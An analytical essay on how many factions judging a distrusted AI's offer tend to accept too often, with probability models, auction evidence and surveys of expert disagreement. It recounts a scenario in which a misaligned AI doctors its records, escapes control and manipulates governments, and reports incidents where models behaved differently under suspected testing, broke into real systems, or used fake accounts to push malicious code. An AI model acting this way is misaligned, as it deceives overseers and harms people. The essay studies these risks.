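# The unilateralist's curse when many factions judge whether an AI can be trusted

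## Many factions, one distrusted AI, and an offer that any of them can accept

The unilateralist's curse arises when several people, companies or states can each take a step that affects all of them without needing the others' permission. If the step is a bad one, most of them will probably see that and hold back. But it will still be taken if even one of them misjudges it, and the more of them there are, the more likely that is. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named the problem and showed that it affects even well-meaning agents whose mistakes are purely random.

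The curse could matter a great deal if an AI system that many people distrust offers to help anyone who will accept. A faction here is any state, company, army or movement that can accept the AI's help without the others' consent. Each faction estimates how dangerous the AI is. The one with the lowest estimate tends to be the one that accepts, so it has probably underestimated the danger, even if the factions are right on average.

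### A scenario of such an offer

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes this situation. In an imagined 2027, a fictional American company has built Agent-4, an AI that far outperforms human experts at AI research, hacking and biology. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. It is also "adversarially" misaligned, meaning that its long-term goals conflict with those of its makers and it knows it has to work against them to get what it wants.

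Readers of the scenario know this, but the governments in it have to work it out from tests. After a leaked memo raises the alarm, the US president orders Agent-4 and a rival company's model, Elara-3, to examine each other. Over a week the two AIs run hundreds of tests, including some that no human team could have designed. Elara-3 grows confident, correctly, that Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damaging evidence from its own records, and it draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's. Human scientists find the results ambiguous. The White House concludes that Agent-4 is "more likely than not to be misaligned" and orders its shutdown. Experts in China read the published results and lean the other way, steered in part by a Chinese AI that is secretly allied with Agent-4. The public gets only a redacted version of the report, so most foreign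 governments have less evidence than the White House had.

Copies of Agent-4 then escape its developers' control, and any government with enough computing power can run one. Agent-4 contacts political leaders in several dozen nations. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It concedes that they have reason not to trust it completely, but argues that they should trust the United States even less. It offers help with problems at home, and technological and military advances that would let them match the Americans for a time. It says they could watch everything it does and switch it off if it ever stopped acting in the national interest. Countries that decline will fall behind those that accept. It also mentions personal and political gain to leaders who might be tempted.

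The United States threatens to expel the diplomats of any country that hosts Agent-4 and to restrict trade with it. As a counter-offer, it promises access to Elara-3 and a share of 15% of its AI computing power to countries that let American inspectors into their large data centres. Its closest allies agree at once, and some other countries follow. More than a dozen refuse, among them Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, and start using Agent-4. They begin with low-stakes tasks, but as tensions rise, many put it in charge of targeting for drones and cruise missiles.

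The scenario is useful because it spells out who decides, what they know and what they stand to gain, but it isn't evidence about what will happen. Its main author considers the events the most likely course, and two colleagues find them at least plausible, though one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks the story moves a bit too fast and turns out a bit too well. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates things AI systems have already done, such as breaking into other people's computers and out of their own test environments, from full escape, which was still hypothetical in October 2026.

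### What each faction weighs

A faction compares the catastrophe risk, the probability that accepting the AI's help ends in disaster for all factions, with its acceptance threshold, the risk below which it accepts. If the faction would gain *B* from the help and lose *L* in a catastrophe, accepting looks worthwhile when *B* is larger than the risk multiplied by *L*, so the threshold is *B*/*L*. (This counts the benefit even if catastrophe follows. Counting it only when there is no catastrophe gives *B*/(*B* + *L*), which is almost the same when *L* is much larger than *B*.) If *B* is 3 and *L* is 100, the threshold is 3%. Of two factions with these stakes, one that puts the risk at 2% accepts and one that puts it at 5% refuses.

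A faction that thinks an AI is probably aligned may still refuse its offer if its threshold for accepting risk is low, as China does in the scenario. Chinese experts lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is aligned, but the government still freezes its copies. It worries about sabotage, and it gives up little by refusing because it already has a model that is nearly as capable. Countries without such a model have much more to gain from the offer, so their thresholds are higher. Some of the dozen or so hosts may therefore have judged the danger about as well as everyone else and accepted because they wanted the help more. The curse concerns the other possible reason for accepting, which is an error in estimating the danger.

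An estimate is unbiased if its errors average zero over many repetitions, but any single estimate may still be far off. Suppose the true risk of catastrophe is 10% and five factions, each with a threshold of 5%, estimate it at 4%, 7%, 10%, 13% and 16%. The average is correct. All five should refuse, but the faction at 4% accepts. With another AI and another round of tests, a different faction might have had the lowest estimate and accepted instead.

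The estimates in the scenario are biased, because Agent-4 tampers with its records and covertly spreads doubt about the American tests. This manipulation lowers estimates everywhere, which makes matters worse. But the problem in the five-faction example would remain even without the manipulation.

### The curse, with a thermostat and some rabbits

Bostrom and colleagues define a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can undertake an initiative, or spoil it, whatever the other members do. Each member judges the initiative's value independently and may overestimate or underestimate it. If the true value is negative, a larger group is more likely to contain someone who overestimates it enough to go ahead, so groups undertake such initiatives too often. When the initiative is accepting an AI's offer, overestimating its value mostly means underestimating the risk of catastrophe.

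In one of their hypothetical examples, each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations has become able to cool the planet on its own by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. The nations consider this separately, and nineteen decide against it. One estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the global average temperature falls by almost one degree.

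Another example is historical. In the mid-nineteenth century Australia had virtually no wild rabbits, though many people could have brought some in. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a couple of dozen from England, reportedly remarking that "a few rabbits could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Four conditions produce the curse:

- several agents are each able to act;
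- the act affects all of them;
- each agent decides on a private judgment that contains error;
- one act is enough to bring about the result.

Bostrom and colleagues also assume, to keep the model simple, that the initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it and that everyone cares only about the common good. They do not assume that the act is irreversible. They expect a milder form of the curse even when the group can undo the act, because undoing it takes resources and the damage may come before anyone notices. So Agent-4's assurance that its hosts can always switch it off would not remove the problem, even if it were true.

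### How well an AI's offer fits

Many agents could act in this scenario, since a government needs only a copy of the AI and enough computers. But fewer may be able to go ahead over other people's objections, and geoengineering shows how large the difference can be. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, asked which states could cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century. This would take a fleet of a hundred or more specialised aircraft of a kind that does not yet exist. They found that about ten states could build such a fleet, but they argue that only the United States and China could carry the programme through against strong opposition.

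An AI running in a government's own data centre looks harder to stop than a hundred aircraft flying for years. The hosts in the scenario go ahead despite the threat of sanctions from the most powerful state in the world, and American inspectors can enter only the countries that have agreed to let them in. Even there, inspectors need a way to recognise Agent-4 on a server, and the AI Futures Project is very unsure that one would work. Some factions that receive the message still don't count, because they lack the computers or can't withstand the pressure, but the number that do count is probably well above two.

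The condition that the act affects everyone is met almost by definition, because a catastrophe would be a disaster for every faction. Bostrom's agents weigh the good of the whole group, but a faction that hosts Agent-4 keeps most of the gains and shares the danger with everyone else. It therefore has a motive to accept even if it makes no error, and outsiders can find it hard to tell self-interest from error. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) takes up an older argument that, among the countries able to act, the one most vulnerable to climate change will set the global temperature. That country acts first because it needs the cooling most, even if it has misjudged nothing.

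Governments in the scenario make private judgments that contain error. They see different amounts of the evidence and get advice from different experts and, in some cases, different AIs. AI Safety Fundamentals, which runs introductory courses on the subject, lists misjudgment among the reasons an actor might deploy a dangerous system, and suggests that overconfidence is especially likely when the arguments for danger are complex, theoretical and about catastrophes that have never happened. The assumption that errors are independent fits the scenario less well. If every government has read the same doctored records, they will share many of their errors.

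It is much less clear whether one acceptance is enough. AI Safety Fundamentals reports two versions of an argument that humanity could permanently lose control. In one, a single organisation deploys a highly capable misaligned AI. In the other, many businesses, though a small share of all businesses, deploy a somewhat capable one. The scenario is closer to the second version. Agent-4 has more than a dozen national hosts and an allied AI that controls much of China's military technology, yet the two AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10%. If that risk is divided evenly among a dozen hosts, each acceptance adds less than one percentage point. This calculation is crude, since hosts differ and the risk need not grow in equal steps, but it suggests that no single government's acceptance is enough to doom the world in this scenario.

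If catastrophe requires several factions to accept, the curse weakens but doesn't disappear. Suppose it takes twelve hosts out of forty factions, all with the same threshold. The outcome then depends on the twelfth-lowest estimate instead of the lowest. That estimate is still below the middle, so the group still leans towards accepting, though by much less. If it took about half of the factions, this lean would disappear. But early hosts give the AI computing power and a route into military systems, which may make later hosts less necessary.

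Geoengineering has the same complication. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* briefing says that it could require a commitment of many decades or longer, depending on how much cooling is intended, so others would have a long time to object. The condition is more defensible if it requires only that one acceptance be enough to expose everyone to some added risk. This version holds for Agent-4, and the curse applies to the added risk.

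Bostrom's assumption that the value is the same whoever acts fits worst of all, as the rabbits illustrate. In *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022) analysed genetic data from 187 rabbits. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 fell into one closely related group spread across the continent, which the team traced to the 24 animals that reached Austin in 1859. That one introduction was enough, but Austin was far from the first to bring in rabbits. According to the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle*, five arrived with the first British settlers in 1788, and people made at least 90 further importations before 1859. None of those populations became invasive. The earlier animals were mostly domestic, while Austin's had wild ancestry, which Alves and colleagues think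 left them better adapted to the country. Many people before Austin had therefore done much the same thing, rather than wisely refusing, and their luck in not causing an invasion made his remark about a few rabbits more reasonable than it now sounds.

Hosts of an AI differ in a similar way. When the AIs in the scenario finally settle for shares of the universe instead of a takeover, China's model gets twice as much as Agent-4, partly because the Chinese government behind it is far more powerful than any of Agent-4's hosts. A small state that keeps the AI on routine paperwork presumably adds less danger than a nuclear power that lets it choose targets, though the difference may be smaller than the small state believes, because Agent-4 hacks into the military software of countries that don't hand over their weapons. If the danger really is smaller when a particular faction accepts, that faction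 may have the lowest estimate of all and be right. Its estimate is most suspect when the faction resembles those that refused, both in its power and in what it means to let the AI do.

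## Why the faction that accepts has usually underestimated the danger

When all the factions should refuse, the chance that at least one accepts depends on the number of factions, the size of their errors, and how far the true risk lies above the acceptance threshold. This chance is easy to calculate with a few assumptions about the errors.

### The chance that at least one faction gets it wrong

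Bostrom and colleagues model an initiative whose true value *V* nobody knows. Each of *N* agents forms an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error. The errors average zero and are independent, so knowing one agent's error doesn't help predict another's. An agent goes ahead if its estimate is above zero.

Suppose *V* is negative, so everyone should hold back. An agent goes ahead by mistake only if its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero. Call the chance of this *p*. The agent then holds back with probability 1 − *p*. Since the errors are independent, the chance that all *N* agents hold back is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is

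1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Bostrom and colleagues calculate this for a true value of −1 and errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation, or typical size, of 1. An agent wrongly goes ahead if its error exceeds 1, which happens 15.9% of the time. They write that the chance of someone going ahead passes 50% with four agents, but the formula gives 49.9% for four and 57.8% for five. For twenty agents, the number of nations in their geoengineering example, it gives 97%.

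The opposite mistake is much rarer. If the true value is +1, each agent wrongly holds back 15.9% of the time, but the group misses out only if every agent holds back. With five agents, that happens about once in 10,000 cases. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, point out that the group's mistakes are nearly all wrong acts, even though individual errors are equally likely in either direction. They also prove that the chance of a wrong act approaches 1 as *N* grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the initiative is so bad that even the largest possible error can't make it look good.

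### Eleven factions and a 10% risk

The factions judging an AI's offer are estimating a probability, which can't go below 0 or above 1. A faction facing a 10% risk can overestimate it by 30 percentage points, but it can't underestimate it by more than 10. The errors are easier to model in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *r*/(1 − *r*) for a risk *r*, because that scale has no lower or upper limit. A risk of 10% is −2.20 in log-odds, and a risk of 3% is −3.48.

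Suppose the true catastrophe risk is 10% and each of eleven factions will accept the AI only if it estimates the risk is below 3%, so all of them should refuse. The errors in their estimates are independent and average zero in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of estimates therefore fall between 3.9% and 23%.

The threshold lies 1.28 below the truth in log-odds, so a faction wrongly accepts if its estimate is more than 1.28 standard deviations too low. That happens about 10% of the time. The chance that all eleven factions refuse is about 0.9^11, or 31%, so at least one wrongly accepts about 69% of the time.

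Exactly one faction is willing to accept in about 38% of cases, and two or more are willing in about 30%. When several are willing, the first to answer may not have the lowest estimate. But with a true risk of 10% and a threshold of 3%, any faction that accepts has estimated the risk at less than a third of its true value.

The size of the lowest estimate can be calculated too. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a general formula for the average position of each estimate when *N* of them stand in order. For the lowest, measured in standard deviations from the truth, it comes to

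*N* ∫ *x* (1 − Φ(*x*))ᴺ⁻¹ φ(*x*) d*x*

Here φ(*x*) is the height of the bell curve at *x*, and Φ(*x*) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of *x*. A faction whose error is *x* has the lowest estimate if the other *N* − 1 errors are all higher, and the probability of that is (1 − Φ(*x*))ᴺ⁻¹. Any of the *N* factions could have the lowest estimate, so there is a factor of *N* in front. The integral averages *x* over all its possible values.

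With eleven factions, the lowest estimate is on average 1.59 standard deviations below the truth, which corresponds to a risk of about 2.2%. The same calculation for each rank, from lowest to highest, gives a typical set of estimates: 2.2%, 3.7%, 5.1%, 6.5%, 8.2%, 10%, 12%, 15%, 19%, 24% and 35%. The faction with the lowest estimate accepts, and the other ten refuse.

The high estimates in this set are further from 10%, in percentage points, than the low ones. Errors that average zero in log-odds therefore make the average probability slightly too high, at about 13.4% over many repetitions. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that random error pushes the average forecast towards 50% because the probability scale is compressed near 0 and 1. The median doesn't have this bias. In this example, the factions' average estimate of the danger is slightly too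 high, even though the faction that accepts greatly underestimates it.

### A low estimate is not always a harmful one

The example combines the claim that the lowest estimate tends to be too low with the claim that factions accept harmful offers too often. One can be true without the other.

The lowest estimate of the danger is usually too low, whatever the threshold for accepting and whether or not any faction accepts. If each faction is as likely to overestimate as to underestimate, the lowest of eleven estimates is too high only when all eleven factions overestimate, which happens once in 2,048 cases. With five factions, it happens once in 32.

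Whether the low estimate does harm depends on the true risk. Suppose accepting is worthwhile when the risk is below 3%. If the true risk is 2%, the lowest of eleven estimates is typically around 0.4%, which is a large error but still leads to the right decision. If the true risk is 50%, the lowest estimate is typically around 17%, which is much too low but still far above the threshold, so at least one faction accepts in only about 0.3% of cases.

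The harm comes mainly from intermediate levels of risk. Suppose again that the help is worth 3 to a faction and a catastrophe is worth −100. If the true risk is 5%, some faction accepts 98% of the time, but it loses only 2 on average (a benefit of 3 minus 5% of 100). If the true risk is 20%, the average loss from accepting is 17, but some faction accepts only 18% of the time. Multiplying the chance that some faction accepts by its average loss gives an expected loss of about 2 at a true risk of 5%, 4.8 at 10%, 3.1 at 20% and 0.1 at 50%. With errors of this size, the curse does the most damage when an AI is a few times more dangerous than the factions would tolerate, because they almost always refuse one that is far more dangerous.

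This is reassuring only if the factions' errors are moderate. If the standard deviation of those errors is 2 instead of 1, there is about a 37% chance that at least one of eleven factions accepts an AI that has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe.

### More factions, or larger errors

The number of factions and the size of their errors affect the two claims differently. In the table below, the true risk is always 10% and the threshold is always 3%. The typical lowest estimate is the average of the lowest estimates in log-odds, converted back to a probability.

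| Factions | Standard deviation of errors (log-odds) | Chance that a given faction wrongly accepts | Chance that at least one does | Typical lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 10% | 41% | 3.4% |
| 11 | 1 | 10% | 69% | 2.2% |
| 20 | 1 | 10% | 88% | 1.7% |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 6% | 4.8% |
| 11 | 1.5 | 20% | 91% | 1.0% |

The lowest estimate of the danger falls sharply as the number of factions grows from one to five. It falls only from 2.2% to 1.7% as the number grows from eleven to twenty, because very large errors are rare and each added faction is unlikely to set a new low. The chance of a wrong acceptance still rises from 69% to 88% over that second range.

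As a group with independent errors grows, its average estimate tends to move closer to the truth, while its most extreme estimate moves further away. Bostrom and colleagues compare the curse with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about why large groups can judge well. The average of eleven log-odds estimates has a standard deviation of only 0.3, so the same eleven factions could give excellent advice when their judgments are combined, as in a majority vote, but be dangerous when each can act alone.

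In this example, halving every faction's error would reduce the danger more than removing ten of the eleven factions. It would cut the chance of a wrong acceptance from 69% to about 6%, while leaving a single faction with the original error would cut it to 10%. The threshold would then be 2.56 standard deviations from the truth instead of 1.28, and errors that large are very rare under a bell curve. Better estimates would help less if large errors are more common than the bell curve implies, which seems plausible for judgments about an unfamiliar AI.

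General caution also helps, but additional factions can cancel it out. Suppose factions overestimate the risk by half a unit of log-odds on average, so that a typical faction puts a 10% risk at about 15%. The chance that at least one of eleven accepts then falls from 69% to 34%, but with thirty such factions it is back at 68%. The 2013 paper by Bostrom and colleagues makes the more general point that pessimism may offset the curse when there are few agents, but the chance of a wrong act still grows with their number as long as an agent could make a large enough error.

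### The same pattern in auctions

Governments deciding whether to accept help from a dangerous AI face a problem similar in structure to an auction. No experiment has had governments make this decision repeatedly, but people have studied auctions for decades. When several bidders compete for something worth the same to all of them, such as the oil under a stretch of seabed, the highest bid usually comes from whoever most overestimated its value. Economists call this the winner's curse. In a passage that Thaler (1988) quotes, Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote that a company that wins a tract against two or three others may feel fine, but one that wins against fifty should feel "ill".

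*I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) tested this on 419 business students at Boston University. The students bid on collections of coins and paper clips without knowing that each collection was worth $8. They also estimated each collection's value, with a $2 prize for the closest estimate. They bid in groups of 4 to 26 and knew how many people they were bidding against.

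The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, which was too low, and most students bid less than they estimated. Even so, the winning bid averaged $10.01, and the average winner lost about $2. Similarly, when there are enough factions, those that accept the AI tend to underestimate its danger even if the factions are cautious overall.

Bazerman and Samuelson estimated that 20% more uncertainty about the prize would raise the average winning bid by 43%, while 20% more bidders would raise it by only 5%. These estimates loosely fit the calculation for the eleven factions. The equation behind the estimates explained only 18% of the variation in winning bids, and a few wildly inflated bids had a large influence on it. In 22 of the 48 auctions, the average winning bid was below $8.

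*Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) cites a 1989 experiment in which managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts as part of their work, fell for the winner's curse in the laboratory and did no better than students. Governments deciding whether to trust an AI would presumably have even less practice, since few of them would have faced such a decision before.

A bidder in an auction can protect itself by bidding less, but a faction in this model can only accept or refuse the AI's offer. A faction that wrongly accepts also endangers all the others, whereas a bidder who pays too much bears the loss alone. Because of these differences, the auction evidence supports the claim that the most optimistic judge tends to win and to be wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how large the errors about an AI would be.

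### What "the true risk" means

The calculation treats each estimate as the true risk plus noise. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) calls this the "measurement error framework" and finds it implausible. It is debatable whether a one-off event has a true probability at all. Even if it does, forecasters' estimates are unlikely to differ from it only by independent noise. Forecasters more likely disagree because they have different information.

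A reasonable answer to the first worry is to define the true risk as the estimate an ideal forecaster would make from all the factions' combined evidence. A faction's error is then the difference between its own estimate and the forecaster's.

The worry about information is more serious, because a low estimate of the danger may come from better evidence. If one government has inspected an AI closely and found good reasons to trust it, while ten others have only read the news, the lowest estimate could well be the most accurate. But a government that accepts can also be less informed than one that doesn't. Some of the governments that accept Agent-4's help have not seen all the evidence that worried the White House.

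The argument is therefore strongest when the factions have evidence of roughly equal quality and nobody knows in advance whose is misleading. A faction that knows it has seen more than the others has some reason to trust its low estimate of the danger. But it would need to be confident that the others don't also have evidence it lacks, and a government can rarely know that about its rivals. Shared errors also mean that there are fewer independent judgments than factions.

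### Offers that come back

An AI that every faction has refused can repeat its offer. Suppose it makes the offer to the same eleven factions in three rounds, and each faction's errors are independent from one round to the next. The chance that all eleven refuse is 31% in one round but only 3% in all three. The chance that at least one faction wrongly accepts therefore rises from 69% to about 97%, the same as if thirty-three factions had each judged the offer once.

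It is extreme to assume that the factions' new errors are completely independent of their earlier ones. If they consult the same experts about the same evidence, they will probably repeat their earlier answers, and the chance will stay close to 69%. Real cases would fall between these two extremes.

Because the errors are new in each round, each round also gives a faction new information, which it can use if it waits. If every faction waited until the third round and acted on the average of its own three estimates, the errors would shrink and the chance of a wrong acceptance would be only about 14%. The 97% figure applies when factions act on their current estimate in each round. Waiting works only if every faction does it, because the first round alone leads to an acceptance 69% of the time.

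Repeated decisions favour acceptance because a faction can always reconsider a refusal but may find it hard to take back an acceptance. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He resolved to tell no one, but changed his mind when the war broke out because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. By confiding in colleagues, he set off Britain's own atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, though whether he was wrong to speak is still open to argument.

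If the three offers come from three different AIs, each as dangerous as the one in the example, then on average about two of the three offers will be wrongly accepted by at least one faction.

### The same gamble, taken many times

More acceptances can also increase the danger even when nobody has made an error. Suppose eleven factions each accept help from a different AI, and everyone correctly agrees that each AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. Each AI's risk is below the 3% threshold, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%.

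This resembles the formula for the curse, where *p* is the chance that a faction misjudges the offer. In the repeated gamble, the 2% is instead the chance that an acceptance leads to disaster even though the faction judged the offer correctly.

This difference affects how likely a catastrophe can become. In the earlier example of a single AI with a true risk of 10%, suppose the outcome would be the same whichever faction accepted its help. With eleven factions, the chance of catastrophe is 69% of 10%, or 6.9%. More factions would push this towards 10% but never past it, because acceptances after the first add no risk. If each acceptance were instead a separate 10% gamble, the chance would be 10.5% with eleven factions and would keep climbing towards certainty as more joined.

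Agent-4 is between these cases. Its copies share the same goals, so if one is treacherous, the others probably are too. But each new host still adds some danger.

A perfectly accurate test would remove the curse from the eleven-faction example, because every faction would learn that the risk was 10% and refuse. It would not help the eleven factions that each accept a known risk of 2%. They would have to accept fewer offers or find safer AIs.

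## How far assessments of the same AI differ, and how much error they share

In the eleven-faction example, a typical estimate of the danger is off by about one unit of log-odds, and the factions' errors are independent. The curse is stronger if real errors are larger, and weaker if the factions share them. Surveys give a rough idea of how large the errors are. Nobody has measured how much of the error is shared, but several organisations have assessed the same AI models, and their assessments show where shared errors come from.

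### How far experts and forecasters disagree

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey used three wordings of a question about how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% for two of the wordings and 10% for the third. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

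Suppose the answers follow a bell curve in log-odds with a median of 5%, and 38% of them are at 10% or above. Their standard deviation is then about 2.4, more than twice that in the eleven-faction example. If the factions' errors were that large and independent, at least one of the eleven would wrongly accept about 98% of the time.

That is probably too pessimistic. The researchers were answering a question about all future AI, and many of them presumably spent only a few minutes on it and gave a round number. A government with test results for one particular AI should make smaller errors. Still, a standard deviation of 1 doesn't seem too high.

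More thought doesn't seem to bring people's estimates closer, at least on the longer-range questions. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) spent months comparing arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.1%. Both gaps are about two units of log-odds, and the discussion hardly narrowed them.

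For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, while the sceptics' was 0.12%. The organisers chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap is a poor guide to how much a typical pair of experts would differ. But it shows how far apart informed people can remain after discussing the question at length.

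Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views also cluster into two main camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Governments that take advice from the same camp will make similar mistakes, so the number of governments matters less than whether any of them listens to the wrong camp.

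All these answers predate the models that companies were testing in 2026, so the medians may have moved. More importantly, surveys can only measure how much people differ, not how much error they share. If every respondent makes the same error, the median moves but the spread stays the same.

### Anthropic and METR on the same models

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses the danger from the models the company had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. One part concerns misalignment in high-stakes settings, such as a model that sabotages safety research or copies itself out of the company's control. Anthropic rated this risk "low". It raised the rating from "very low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

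Much of Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to work against oversight without leaving signs. In tests, the models reasoned poorly when they couldn't write their thoughts down, and they were poor at hiding what they did. If the claim is right, the lack of evidence for serious misalignment is reassuring, because Anthropic would probably have noticed such misalignment. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic concedes many of its other claims would fail if this one did. He also objects that a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them in the tests that look for them.

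METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. But they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

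METR had read Anthropic's internal version of the assessment, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government that had read only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring more than METR did, even if it had reasoned just as carefully.

The agreement on "low" is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's document and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could find gaps in the argument, but misleading results from Anthropic's tests would have misled METR too. The two organisations also reached the same rating for different reasons, so they could disagree sharply about Mythos 5's successor. Limited capabilities stop being reassuring once capabilities improve, whereas good alignment training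 might go on working.

METR had much better access, including extensive private data, when it examined how far Anthropic's models were speeding up AI research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the models had plausibly crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published version, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. So even assessors who have seen the same private evidence can interpret it differently, and outsiders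 can't check either interpretation.

Preparing for outside review can also reveal a mistake. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which a model had reached the real internet. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into real systems. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, it came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. But Claude did the detailed reading of the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first pass of this larger search, so a blind spot in Claude could have affected both the search and the behaviour it was looking for.

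*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or has only taught it to do well on the tests. Without a settled method, each assessor has to rely on its own judgment, which probably makes assessments differ more, although relying on the same few tests makes them differ less.

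### When the model suspects a test

Nearly every assessment of an AI relies on observing its behavior in tests, which is a problem if the AI can tell it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which examines many new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

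This doesn't mean that the model behaved differently 96% of the time, because a model can suspect that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, which counts the cases where evidence from inside the model connects the suspicion to a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

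Tests can make an AI look safer or more dangerous than it is. A misaligned AI that wants people to trust it would behave better when it suspects a test, so everyone who relied on tests would underestimate the danger. But an AI might also behave worse if it thinks that nothing in a test is real. Something like this may have happened in July 2026, when AISI was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills with a live internet connection. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). It took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

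AISI's researchers doubt that a sincere belief that the targets were simulated explains much of the model's behaviour. Such a belief would make the incident weaker evidence of how the model treats real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran versions of the test and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies and recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

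AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tried in this setting. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models did better because training had improved or because the models were more aware of being tested. Better training would mean the newer models are safer, but if they were more aware of being tested, they may be just as dangerous and the tests less informative. Running more of the same tests wouldn't settle the question.

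Test awareness could make all the factions' risk estimates too low at once. If it lowered every estimate by one unit of log-odds, a typical faction would put a 10% risk at about 4%, and a single faction would wrongly accept the AI 39% of the time instead of 10%. If the rest of their errors were independent, at least one of eleven factions would almost always accept it.

It is also getting harder for a faction to rely less on tests and more on watching the AI at work after accepting it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that help overseers catch an AI misbehaving are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

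### Different evidence, error and different values

One faction may accept an AI that ten others refuse because it has different evidence, has different values, or has made an error. This is a case of the unilateralist's curse only if the faction has underestimated the danger.

Different values change how much risk a faction will accept, but not its estimate of the risk. Suppose two governments both put the risk at 4%, and only the one that is losing a war accepts it. A frank talk would not change that government's mind, because the two already agree about the danger.

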